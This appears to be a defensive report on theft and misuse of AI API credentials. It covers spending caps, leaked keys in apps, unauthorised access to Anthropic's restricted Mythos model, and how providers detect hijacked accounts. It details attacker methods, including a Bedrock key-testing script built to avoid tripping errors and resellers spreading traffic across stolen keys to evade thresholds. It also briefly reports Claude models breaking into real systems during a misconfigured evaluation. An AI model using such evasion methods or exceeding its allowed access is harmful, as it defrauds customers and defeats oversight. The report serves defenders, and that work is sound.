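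One of Google's two layers of spending caps applies automatically and depends on a customer's payment history. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's billing page, lists monthly caps of $250 for new paying accounts, $2,000 for the next tier, and between $20,000 and more than $100,000 for the top tier. At its usual spending, the Mexican company that received an $82,314 bill would qualify for the top tier in about six months. The automatic cap could then allow between about a quarter of such a bill and all of it.

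Customers can set the other cap themselves, as Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains. It covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Google estimates spending at list price, before subtracting credits, so this cap can stop a thief who is using up free credits. METR was in that situation with a different company. If a customer responding to an attack lifts the cap to get its product working again, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the customer also raises the amount.

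On Amazon Bedrock, customers have mostly had to stop the spending themselves. AWS (2026) now automatically checks for unusual spending on other companies' models and sends an alert. But according to AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, alerts do not stop spending, and a hard limit needs an extra mechanism. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes how to build one for individual users. The version that uses billing records reacts after about an hour, while the one that uses request logs reacts almost immediately. AWS also has a newer spend limit that pauses resources at a set amount, but customers should check that it covers their Bedrock use before relying on it.

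A cap helps only if the thief can't change it. OpenAI and Google both require separate management permissions to change a cap, so a program's everyday credential should never have those permissions.

### How much each measure saves

The loss from a stolen credential is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone revokes it, up to any cap. No cap takes effect instantly, so the attacker also gets whatever they can spend during the delay:

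*loss = the smaller of (rate × time to revocation) and (cap + rate × delay)*

METR lost about $29,000 a day for 21 days, or roughly $600,000 in total. For a much harsher test, suppose that an attacker ran up $1 million in eight hours, or $125,000 an hour. Google's investigators reported $1 million as the highest total, and one of the intrusions they described lasted about eight hours. The two figures may come from different victims, so this combination may not have happened.

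| Defence | At METR's rate, for 21 days | At $125,000 an hour, for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hour-long token, thief has only a copy | $1,200 | $125,000 |
| Hour-long token, attacker is still on the machine | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Daily cap of $5,000, enforced at once | $105,000 | $5,000 |
| Daily cap of $5,000, enforced after ten minutes | $109,000 | $26,000 |

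A token that expires after an hour greatly limits the damage from a stolen copy used at the rate seen in the METR incident, but it doesn't stop an attacker who still has access to the server. The attacker in that incident had installed a backdoor on the server and could probably have collected new tokens for three weeks.

The cap works in both situations, but at the higher rate most of the spending could happen during the delay before the cap takes effect. An attacker would reach $5,000 in under two and a half minutes and could spend about $21,000 more during a ten-minute delay. The ten-minute figure comes from *Feature Request*, a forum post in which a customer objects to the delay in Google's project caps and asks for prepaid credit with an instant cutoff.

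The main spending caps that OpenAI and Google document are monthly, which is too long a period to contain a fast attack. A customer willing to spend $5,000 a day would need a monthly cap of about $150,000, and the faster attacker could use all of that in 72 minutes. Providers could limit the loss by offering daily or hourly caps.

The customer's own requests also count toward the cap, so once a thief has used it up, the customer's product stops too. In METR's case this would have happened a little over four hours into each day. That should have been a useful warning, although METR's staff had grown used to messages about exceeded limits.

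### Revoking keys that appear in public

Providers can also revoke leaked keys sooner by searching public sources for them. Many API keys begin with a recognisable string, so a scanner can search newly published code for that string, check whether any key it finds still works, and have it disabled. GitGuardian's *AWS Bedrock Long-term API key* describes a detector for Bedrock keys that includes a validity check and a way to revoke them. Google says its new authorization keys allow it to quickly stop the use of leaked keys that its systems detect.

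The scanner has to be very fast, since thieves can test an exposed key within seconds and resellers can be using it within minutes. If a scanner revokes a key after five minutes, the attacker in the stress test will already have spent about $10,000, though the attacker who stole METR's key would have spent only $100. Scanning also can't find a key that never appears in public, such as METR's.

### Keys inside phone apps

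Phone apps also leak credentials in their network traffic, which code scanners can miss. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 5,619 AI-related iPhone apps in the US App Store, sampled 1,092 of them, and kept the 444 that were free to use and had AI features they could test. They sent each phone's traffic through a computer they controlled, extracted any credentials, and replayed the request with a harmless prompt to see whether it still worked.

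It worked for 282 apps, or 64%:

- 54 apps sent an API key for an AI provider in readable form. Of these, 42 sent an OpenAI key and 28 also revealed the developer's hidden instructions to the model.
- 92 apps sent requests through the developer's own server, which kept the API key safe but answered anyone who asked.
- 136 apps used a token for the developer's server that the researchers could copy and reuse.

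The 64% figure somewhat overstates the problem. An app has to send some credential to its server, and the phone's owner can generally find it, so many of the 136 tokens may have been working as intended. The first two groups, which are clear failures, make up 146 apps, or 33% of the sample. But 85 apps blocked every attempt to intercept their traffic, and some of those may have leaks too.

The researchers notified the developers and repeated the requests 90 days later. Only 78 apps (28%) refused them, 66 (23%) still answered, 83 had become unreachable, and the rest returned other errors. The study's abstract gives the share that "remained exploitable" as 72%, but that includes the unreachable apps.

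Of the 66 that still answered, 31 were open servers, which their developers could not fix just by replacing a key. In another 30, the tokens should have expired but hadn't. One token was valid for 100 years. Another had a one-hour lifetime, but this gave no protection because the server didn't check it and still accepted the token 128 days after it expired.

A customer's open server is especially awkward for the provider because the API key is safe and all the requests come from the right address. Of the measures here, only the limits on models, speed and spending help.

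Anthropic now offers an alternative to running such a server. An app uses Apple's App Attest service to prove that it is a genuine copy of one the developer registered, and Anthropic gives that phone a one-hour token that can only send messages to the model. The phone's owner could presumably still extract a token and use it until it expires, but there would be no permanent key to find.

### What is on by default

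| Company | On by default | What the customer has to set up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A monthly usage limit based on the customer's tier | Federation, client certificates, address lists, enforced spending caps |
| Anthropic | One-hour lifetime and single-use identity tokens, once federation is in use | Federation, a maximum key lifetime, address lists, App Attest |
| Google (Gemini API) | New keys that work only with Gemini, blocking of leaked keys, a monthly cap based on tier | Address restrictions, a lower spending cap |
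| Amazon (Bedrock) | Alerts about unusual spending on other companies' models, a 12-hour maximum for short-term keys | A ban on long-term keys, a hard limit on spending |
| Microsoft (Entra ID, as the source of identity) | Nothing at the AI provider until an administrator connects the two | A rule that accepts Microsoft identities |

Microsoft vouches for the identity of a program running in its cloud. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how the program can exchange that identity for an OpenAI token, and Anthropic accepts the same kind of identity.

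Google has changed its defaults the most. OpenAI and Anthropic make their strongest protections against credential copying optional, so the customers who use them are mostly those who already take security seriously.

### Why customers keep static keys

Measures that make stolen credentials less useful can also interrupt the customer's own programs. OpenAI tells customers to try client certificates on an unimportant project first and to have a tested way to recover, because once a certificate is active, any program that doesn't present one stops working. Anthropic sends no warning before a key with a lifetime under seven days expires, and customers can't reactivate it afterwards. A restarted program that presents an identity token it has already exchanged also gets an error. After a customer lifts one of Google's spending caps, the service can take up to an hour to recover fully.

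Other companies' tools are often slow to support stronger credentials. When Google changed the format of its keys, some customers' software rejected the new ones. A user in *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys* blamed older versions of coding tools that check for the old format. In *mTLS client certificate support for OpenAI credential*, a user of the automation tool n8n asked for client certificate support and offered to write it. A customer that depends on such a tool can't adopt the stronger credential until someone updates the tool.

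Federation also takes more work to set up than an API key, which a developer can create and paste into a program in a minute. Federation needs an administrator and an identity system that the provider accepts, and a developer's laptop often has no suitable identity of its own. Anthropic still recommends API keys for local development and scripts.

Even customers who switch to federation can leave an old key in use by accident. Anthropic's software looks for an API key before it tries the usual federation settings, so if the old key is still there, the program keeps using it without an error. Anthropic tells customers to check which credential the program is using, remove the old key everywhere, and then delete it. OpenAI's federated tokens don't work with the interface for managing an organisation's account, so a customer that automates that work still has to store a static admin key, which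 is probably the key it would least want stolen.

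## Controlling access to restricted models through partners and contractors

When a thief uses a model that anyone can buy, most of the harm is a bill, which the provider can waive. But a few models can be used to cause harm that a refund can't repair. If an intruder uses a model to find flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, cancelling the charge afterwards does nothing for the people whose computers the intruder then attacks. Spending caps don't help much either, since a useful exploit may cost little to produce.

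Providers offer restricted models only to organisations they have vetted. The restriction therefore depends on how careful those organisations, their contractors and their suppliers are. An attacker needs only one of them to make a mistake, because every partner's login gives access to the same model.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits. One exploit combined four flaws to escape a browser's protections, work that would normally take experts months. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for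 flaws overnight and had complete exploits by morning.

Defenders can use the same ability. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

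David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across these companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of sharing it or having it stolen, independently of everyone else. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

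*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 86% for 2,000 people and 18% for 200. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but the risk depends on the number of people with access, not the number of companies. A provider that approves a company without limiting how many of its staff can log in leaves most of this risk in place.

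### The Discord group's access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Nearly every other account of the incident depends on this report, which relied on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

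The group reportedly got in by combining three things. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and so already had credentials for some of the company's systems. Gizmodo reports that the group also ran bots that searched GitHub for traces of new models. The group also knew how Anthropic had named the web addresses of earlier models and used that to guess the address of Mythos Preview, where the contractor's access worked.

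Some of the naming information reportedly came from a break-in at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that break-in to LiteLLM, the open-source gateway. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, which a second group, Lapsus$, used to get into Mercor and allegedly take about four terabytes of data. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. Kyars's blog post *Mythos* (2026) notes that Mercor confirmed the LiteLLM incident had affected it, but that the claim that terabytes were taken comes from the attackers.

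Anthropic itself confirmed very little:

| Point | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its core systems | Anthropic |
| The group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity work | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
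| The group combined a contractor's access with a guessed address | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| Data from the Mercor break-in helped with the guess | Press reports, including those of Quiroz-Gutierrez and Tom's Hardware |
| The model's exact address | Nobody: Kyars looked for a credible source and found none |

Accounts differ on when the group first got in. Most give 7 April. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, puts it a few days after the release. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* gives 10 April but calls that launch day, which is probably a mistake. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model*, writes that the group tried many times after the model's debut before succeeding, which is hard to reconcile with success on the first day.

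The group's intentions are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware says the group asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes a passage from The Verge saying that the group had also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models. Lindner concluded that China must already have broken in too, but his only evidence was how easily the hobbyists had done it.

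VKTR's coverage of the investigation noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published an outcome since. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes different events, in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real systems because an outside evaluation environment was misconfigured. Those models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. An evaluator's access can therefore be more dangerous than an ordinary partner's.

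### METR's near miss in May

Evaluators are obvious targets for anyone who wants a restricted model. METR, an evaluator, lost an API key for public models in March 2026, and in early May someone warned it that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other sites, scanned newly launched services and sent deceptive messages to staff.

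Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished data accessible through its public website for reading transcripts, the records of what models did in tests. The website accepted read-only database queries from anyone. By default the queries returned only public data, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished results too. The database was supposed to contain only results from publicly available models, but METR had mistakenly included some output from sensitive models.

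The attackers probed this query endpoint in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR had taken the endpoint down when it shut off nearly all its public services after the warning, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. After an independent researcher found and reported the bug, METR took the endpoint offline again and paid a reward. It now runs public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems.

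### Ranking access by sensitivity

METR sorts its data and credentials into four categories:

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Public transcripts and results | None |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and output from public models | Keys for public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and output from private models, or any that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys for non-public models, for hidden reasoning, or for models without their usual safeguards |
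| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

The ranking depends on what a credential gives access to, so two keys that look identical can belong in different categories. A key for a public model stays in category 2 even if the model's developer has agreed not to retain the requests. A key belongs in category 3 if the developer has turned off the model's safeguards or a government has restricted the model. METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind internal barriers and lets its researchers work with the rest fairly freely.

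The ranking works only if each item is kept where its category requires. In May, category 3 data was in a database with only category 2 protection. A program that checks each record's category before loading it, and rejects anything too sensitive for that database, would catch this kind of mistake.

Facts that seem harmless on their own are harder to rank. For example, the way a company names its web addresses doesn't clearly belong in category 3 or 4, but it reportedly helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview.

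### Controls on a partner's access

Kyars argues that the guessable address was not the real failure in the Mythos incident, because many internal addresses are guessable. The failure was apparently that the system accepted the contractor's general access to evaluation tools as permission to use this particular model. A properly designed server treats the address as public knowledge and does the following with each request:

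1. It identifies the person or program from the credential.
2. It looks up which models that identity may use and refuses all others, with the same error whether the model is off limits or doesn't exist.
3. It records the refusal.

Refused requests are worth monitoring because honest users rarely ask for a model they haven't been told about. If Doyle is right that the group tried many times, a record of these refusals could have exposed it before it gained access.

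Each person at a partner also needs their own named account. If a vendor's whole team shares one login, the provider can't count the people using it, can't tell which of them is misusing it, and has to cut off everyone to stop one person. Named accounts make it much easier to find out which insider let friends in, though they don't prevent it.

A provider can also require that these accounts work only on managed devices, meaning computers that the partner or the provider administers. If login also requires a private key stored in each computer's security chip, a copied password won't work on any other computer. An insider could still share a screen or type in other people's questions, but that is slower and more conspicuous than handing over a login, particularly if the provider limits each person's usage.

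Access should end automatically when the contract does. The permission itself needs an end date, and someone at the provider has to approve any extension. Short-lived tokens aren't enough by themselves, because a former contractor's account can keep requesting new ones. An end date might not have helped with Mythos Preview. Breached.company says the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which could suggest the work had ended, but The Next Web describes the person as a current employee of the contractor.

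A security problem can start with a partner's own supplier, as the trail from LiteLLM through Mercor to Anthropic shows. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* recommends giving outside parties only the access their work requires. Providers can also use contracts to bar partners from passing access to subcontractors without approval, and to require approved subcontractors to follow the same rules.

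The contract should also require partners to report break-ins quickly, even when the intruder took no credentials. Mercor's stolen data mattered to Anthropic because it reportedly showed the Discord group where to look for the model. According to Bloomberg, the group had access to the model for two weeks before the story appeared, and Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear whether the company knew before then. METR, by contrast, kept the affected AI company informed throughout its investigation of the March theft.

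### Trusted-access programmes in 2026

Banks must establish who a customer is before opening an account, a duty called "know your customer". AI companies have borrowed the idea for their most capable models. Under a trusted-access programme, approved customers can use models, or versions with fewer safeguards, that the public can't. For example, vetting determines whether a customer gets Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or only the public Fable 5.2.

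Anthropic's programme grew quickly at first. On 2 June, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations. The new ones were spread across 15 countries and worked in industries such as power and healthcare. Anthropic did not name them.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had approved access by organisation, but the order applied to individuals. A provider that doesn't know who is using each login can't block some of a partner's staff without blocking the rest.

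Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal way to release a model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* covers the trouble companies apparently had finding out who was on the government's "trusted partner" list.

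By late August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to companies' security teams for finding flaws, with safeguards and mandatory human review (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*). Providers still need to monitor customers they have vetted, but many of those customers don't want a provider to store their confidential code. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customer data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

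### Who gets left out

Critics object that vetting favours large American companies and leaves small firms and foreign researchers to defend themselves without the best tools. Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners were very large companies, and Lindner expects AI-driven attacks to hurt smaller firms most. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that even CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lacked access in April, when the Discord group had it. In September the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5 over the summer, reportedly learned that it would not get new OpenAI and Anthropic models to test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

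Some of this criticism is aimed at the government. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry saw any factual basis for the action that took Fable offline, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos was objecting to one order, and a person could agree with him and still want providers to vet Mythos users.

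The companies reply that the restrictions are temporary and that they are widening access. OpenAI described its June limits as a step towards general release within weeks. Anthropic says it eventually wants to release Mythos-class models publicly. It put $100 million of usage credits into Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and its June expansion included nonprofits whose code many other programs use. Anthropic also agreed to give the European Union's cybersecurity agency access, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Confidentially Submitted IPO Documents*.

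This is a good answer for software that everyone shares. A small firm benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, even if the firm never uses Mythos. But it helps less with the firm's own website or internal programs, which no Glasswing partner will check. Providers could admit more of these firms at fairly low risk by approving a few named people at each one. A hundred small firms with two users each would be 200 people, a tenth of the larger group in the earlier example. However, their accounts may be easier to steal, and doubling the risk per person raises the total risk about as much as doubling the number of people.

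## Detecting a hijacked customer account and cutting it off

A provider's login check accepts a stolen key that is still valid, because the key doesn't show who is using it. The provider therefore has to look at what the account does after login and judge whether its usual owner would do that. The provider will sometimes be wrong, and cutting off an honest company by mistake can take its product offline.

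The cheapest time to catch a thief is during the short test of a new key, before any serious spending starts.

### How thieves test a key on Amazon Bedrock

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, has published an unusually detailed account of these tests. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, analyses two scripts that Datadog found on VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files. Both go through lists of AWS credentials and save the ones that can run a model. The fuller script works like this:

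1. It asks AWS which account and identity the credential belongs to.
2. In each chosen region, it asks Bedrock for a list of available models.
3. It asks for the account's inference profiles, which are preset routes for running a model.
4. It sends a model the single word "ping" and limits the answer to four tokens. If the model rejects the format of the request, the script tries once more without the limit.
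5. If a model answers, the script can look up the account's promotional credits, which helps the thief estimate what the account is worth.

The script tries small, cheap models first, so the test costs almost nothing. It also has a mode just for Claude, which AWS won't run for an account until the customer has filled in a form about its intended use. If the script gets the error for a missing form, it stops trying Claude in that region, which leaves fewer errors for a defender to notice.

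None of these calls is suspicious alone, and a developer might make most of them on their first day with Bedrock. They are much more suspicious when an account that has never used AI suddenly goes through models in many regions. Datadog recommends watching for this pattern, according to Antipov's *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* (2026; roughly, "One word, 'ping', opens other people's neural networks to hackers").

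Antipov adds that Datadog saw similar activity at 12 organisations in 30 days. At one of them, the intruder obtained lists of models and profiles, but AWS refused the calls to Claude. Datadog also examined a credential-harvesting platform called KMON_NOC. Since 31 August, machines connected with it had tried to collect credentials from more than 80 customers of Datadog's security product. Because these were attempts and Datadog could read only the code of the platform's web pages, the figures don't show how many accounts thieves went on to use.

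Elastic's published detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, raises an alert when one long-term key lists the models and then runs one within 15 minutes, but a thief can easily avoid triggering it. It would miss the thief in Brussels who took one of hrbrmstr's decoy credentials, because that credential was temporary and the thief apparently made a single model call without listing any models first. McCloskey also found two other harvesting platforms that call the model through a different Bedrock function, so a rule needs to cover both functions.

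### Signals of a hijacking

Location is the most obvious signal. A key that has only been used from one company's servers in Ohio looks suspicious when it is used from another country. But many customers and many thieves run on the big clouds, so the provider can't assume that a cloud address is safe or hostile. According to IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements*, AWS addressed one version of this problem in July 2026, when its threat detection service began reporting when a machine inside AWS uses temporary credentials that AWS created for a customer's container (a packaged program) running elsewhere in its cloud. Location checks won't catch an intruder who works from the customer's own server.

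A very high volume of requests can be a strong sign that an account has been hijacked. Shivam (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. When stolen access is resold at lower volumes, the timing of requests can reveal it. Most businesses use a model less at night and at weekends, while a reseller with buyers in many time zones generates steady use around the clock. Speed is also a useful sign when the credential normally belongs to a person. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* covers an AI-run intrusion that made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, which no administrator could do by hand. The same burst might be normal for a credential that belongs to a program.

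Errors can help reveal a stolen key because a working product repeats the same few permitted calls, while a thief has to try different calls to find out what the key allows. A run of denied requests for models the customer has never used, or for regions where it doesn't operate, deserves attention even if the total is small.

When the provider is able to read an account's prompts and answers, they can show whether it has been hijacked. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes how the security company captured the full prompts and answers from a campaign that used hijacked Bedrock access. The text quickly showed that the attacker was running a sexual role-play chat service. Thieves know that logs can expose them, and in the 2024 attacks that Sysdig's researchers analysed, they checked the account's logging settings where they could before sending any real prompts.

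The content of requests may also be the only sign of misuse when no one has stolen a credential. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) mentions people who manipulate a company's support chatbot into doing other work, such as writing code. Those requests come from the right server, use the right key and go to the usual model.

The provider can look for suspicious links between accounts, which an individual customer can't see. One "ping" on one account means little, but a machine that sends a "ping" with 50 unrelated customers' keys in a minute is probably working through a stolen list. The few innocent explanations are mainly contractors and gateways that serve several customers, and the provider can learn who those are. Matching addresses isn't always enough. hrbrmstr also recorded a separate group whose stolen credentials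 turned up on different machines from the ones that had taken them. The provider can compare other traces too, such as the name of the software library that made the request.

A provider could plant decoy keys in places that thieves search, then check which customers' keys a machine tries after using a decoy. hrbrmstr's decoy credentials could only confirm their own identity, but that persuaded the thief that they were real. Decoys have no honest users, so they cause few false alarms, mainly from researchers and well-meaning scanners that test whether a leaked key still works.

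### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Hijacked accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of them hijacked, and its detector catches 95% of hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will find 95 hijackings and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 1,680 hours, a full day's work for 210 people.

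The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

*odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if hijacked ÷ chance of an alarm if honest)*

Before the alarm, the odds that an account is hijacked are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by 95 (95% divided by 1%), which gives 95 to 9,999. A second signal might catch 90% of hijackings and flag 1% of honest accounts. If it also flags the account, the odds rise by another factor of 90, to 8,550 to 9,999, or a 46% chance. This assumes the two signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the account is hijacked, seeing one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing the other.

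| What triggers an alarm | Hijackings found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either signal | 99 or 100 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Both signals, if independent | 85 or 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Both signals, if 20% of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 85 or 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

Requiring both signals misses about ten more hijackings than the first signal alone but cuts the analysts' work to around 31 hours, which four people can do in a day.

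A provider that chooses its signals carelessly should expect results closer to the last row. When an honest customer launches a product, it may move to new servers, switch to a new model and send ten times as many requests, all in the same week, so one innocent event sets off three alarms. Signals work better together when they have different innocent causes. For example, a product launch can cause a jump in volume, but it wouldn't cause the same machine to try other customers' keys.

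These numbers are for a single pass over all the accounts. A provider that runs the check daily could face new false alarms every day, so it should measure how many there are before it lets an alarm block anyone. According to IAMTrail, AWS customers can do this with custom rules introduced in September 2026, which have a "dry run" mode that counts how often a rule would go off without raising alerts. Customers can also switch rules on only for certain accounts, since an action that is routine in one account can be a sign of a break-in elsewhere.

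### What hides a hijacking

Behavioural detection depends on the provider knowing what a customer's normal use looks like. This is hard to establish for a research organisation whose use is always huge and erratic, which is partly why METR's thief went unnoticed for three weeks. The provider can ask such customers to announce large experiments in advance, or to run them under a separate key so that use of the other keys stays steady.

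Resellers can also hide by spreading their requests across many stolen accounts. Suppose a reseller handles 500,000 requests a day through 5,000 stolen keys, or 100 requests per key. A customer that normally sends 10,000 requests a day, give or take 1,000, would see its total rise by 1%, well within its ordinary variation. No threshold on a single account can catch this without also flagging a large share of honest customers. The provider has to look for a common source across accounts, and the reseller can make that harder by sending each key's traffic from a different address. Distillation campaigns use the same tactic with accounts of their own, and the next section covers how providers detect them.

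Some contracts also limit what data the provider may keep. Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. An analyst who gets an alarm the next morning therefore can't read the prompts sent from the account or ask the customer which of them it sent.

There is still a good case for these contracts. A hospital's prompts may describe patients, and a law firm's may contain a client's secrets. If the provider stores them, its employees might read them, a court might order it to hand them over, and an intruder might steal them. Stored text can also leak by accident, as unpublished model output did from the METR database. Keeping every customer's prompts to catch a few hijackings would create a new target worth more to some attackers than the stolen computing.

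The provider can still detect a lot from metadata, the facts about a request other than its text, such as the time, network address, credential, model, number of tokens in and out, and any error. Nearly everything in Datadog's description of the key test is metadata. Even if nobody can read the text, a one-word prompt with a four-token answer stands out by its size, and a sweep across regions is also noticeable. The provider can also run an automatic check on the text while the model is answering and keep only the result. Anthropic's September 2026 system for monitoring misuse without retaining customers' data takes this general approach.

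A customer's program usually sends the same hidden instructions with every request, so a provider could also fingerprint those instructions. It would use a secret key to turn them into a short code (a keyed hash), store the code and discard the text. If an unfamiliar code appeared under the customer's credential, a different program would probably be using that credential. The customer would also trigger this alarm whenever it edited its instructions. Some contracts may forbid storing even the code, so the provider should ask the customer first.

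Metadata is poor at detecting an intruder who uses the customer's usual model at a modest rate from the customer's own server. Without the text, the provider may have to rely on the customer to notice the intrusion.

### Responding in stages

Since most early alarms are false, the first response should do little harm to an honest customer. Later responses can be harsher as the evidence grows.

The provider can slow the account instead of stopping it, by capping use at a multiple of the customer's usual level. A Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month with Google, or $6 a day, received a bill for $82,314. A daily limit of ten times its usual spending would have held the loss to about $120 over two days. The provider can also block models and regions that the customer has never used, which usually causes an honest customer very little trouble.

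**The provider should ask one of the customer's administrators to log in again**, because a program can't answer a login prompt. The provider should end existing sessions at the same time. The Hacker News describes an attacker, which Google calls UNC6993, that built a fake portal and tricked users into pasting in the active token from their real session. Anyone with such a token has already passed the password and second login checks, so they keep access after the real user logs in again unless the old token stops working.

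If the suspicious requests came from a key that can only send messages to a model, revoking that key may be enough. If the intruder controlled an identity that can create other credentials, the provider should instead revoke everything that the intruder's identities created or could have read, including unexpired tokens. In one break-in that Sysdig investigated, the attacker moved through 19 AWS identities and abused Bedrock. The CyberStrikeAI intrusion involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. Google's investigators also saw thieves use a service account's privileges to produce temporary credentials for more powerful accounts.

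Restricting a leaked key is weaker than revoking it. Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reports that 88% of the leaked credentials that researchers tested still worked. The 768 keys in the title gave full control of an account, including 526 root keys, which belong to the account's owner. AWS has a containment policy for leaked keys, but a thief can still do a lot under it. Restricting a key may let the customer's product keep running, so it makes sense for the first few hours.

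The provider should warn the customer through a separate channel, because an intruder with an administrator's account may be able to read its email and dismiss warnings on the provider's website. It should call a phone number or write to a security contact that the customer registered before the incident, and ignore any contact details changed recently. The message needs to identify the stolen key and list the times and IP addresses involved, so the customer can find the compromised machine. Otherwise the customer may put the new key on the same machine, where the thief will copy it too.

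The provider should copy its logs before anyone deletes accounts or keys, because investigators will need to match each request to the account or key that made it. It should store the copy where the customer's administrators can't erase it, since the attacker may have administrator access. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider can ask for permission to store the text of suspicious requests from then on.

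**Finding linked accounts.** After confirming one hijacking, the provider can search its other customers' accounts for the same addresses, software and timing. An account accessed from a machine that a known thief has used is far more likely to be hijacked than one picked at random, so even a weak second signal can justify calling its owner.

Before the provider restores service, the customer confirms which requests were its own, cleans the compromised machine and installs a new credential. The provider then lifts the limits gradually and watches for the suspicious activity to return. If the alarm was false, the provider should restore the account at once, so someone who can do this needs to be on duty at night and at weekends.

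### When to stop a customer's product

Cutting off a customer completely stops its product whether or not a thief was using the key. Waiting costs money only if there is a thief. If *p* is the chance that the account is hijacked, *L* is the thief's spending per hour and *C* is what an hour's outage costs the customer, stopping is cheaper when:

*p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L*

Suppose that an outage costs the customer $1,000 an hour.

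| Rate of theft | Stop the account when the chance of a hijacking is above |
|---|---|
| METR's case, nearly $29,000 a day | 84% |
| $100,000 a day, which some of Google's cases exceeded | 24% |
| $125,000 an hour, the stress test used earlier for spending caps | 0.8% |

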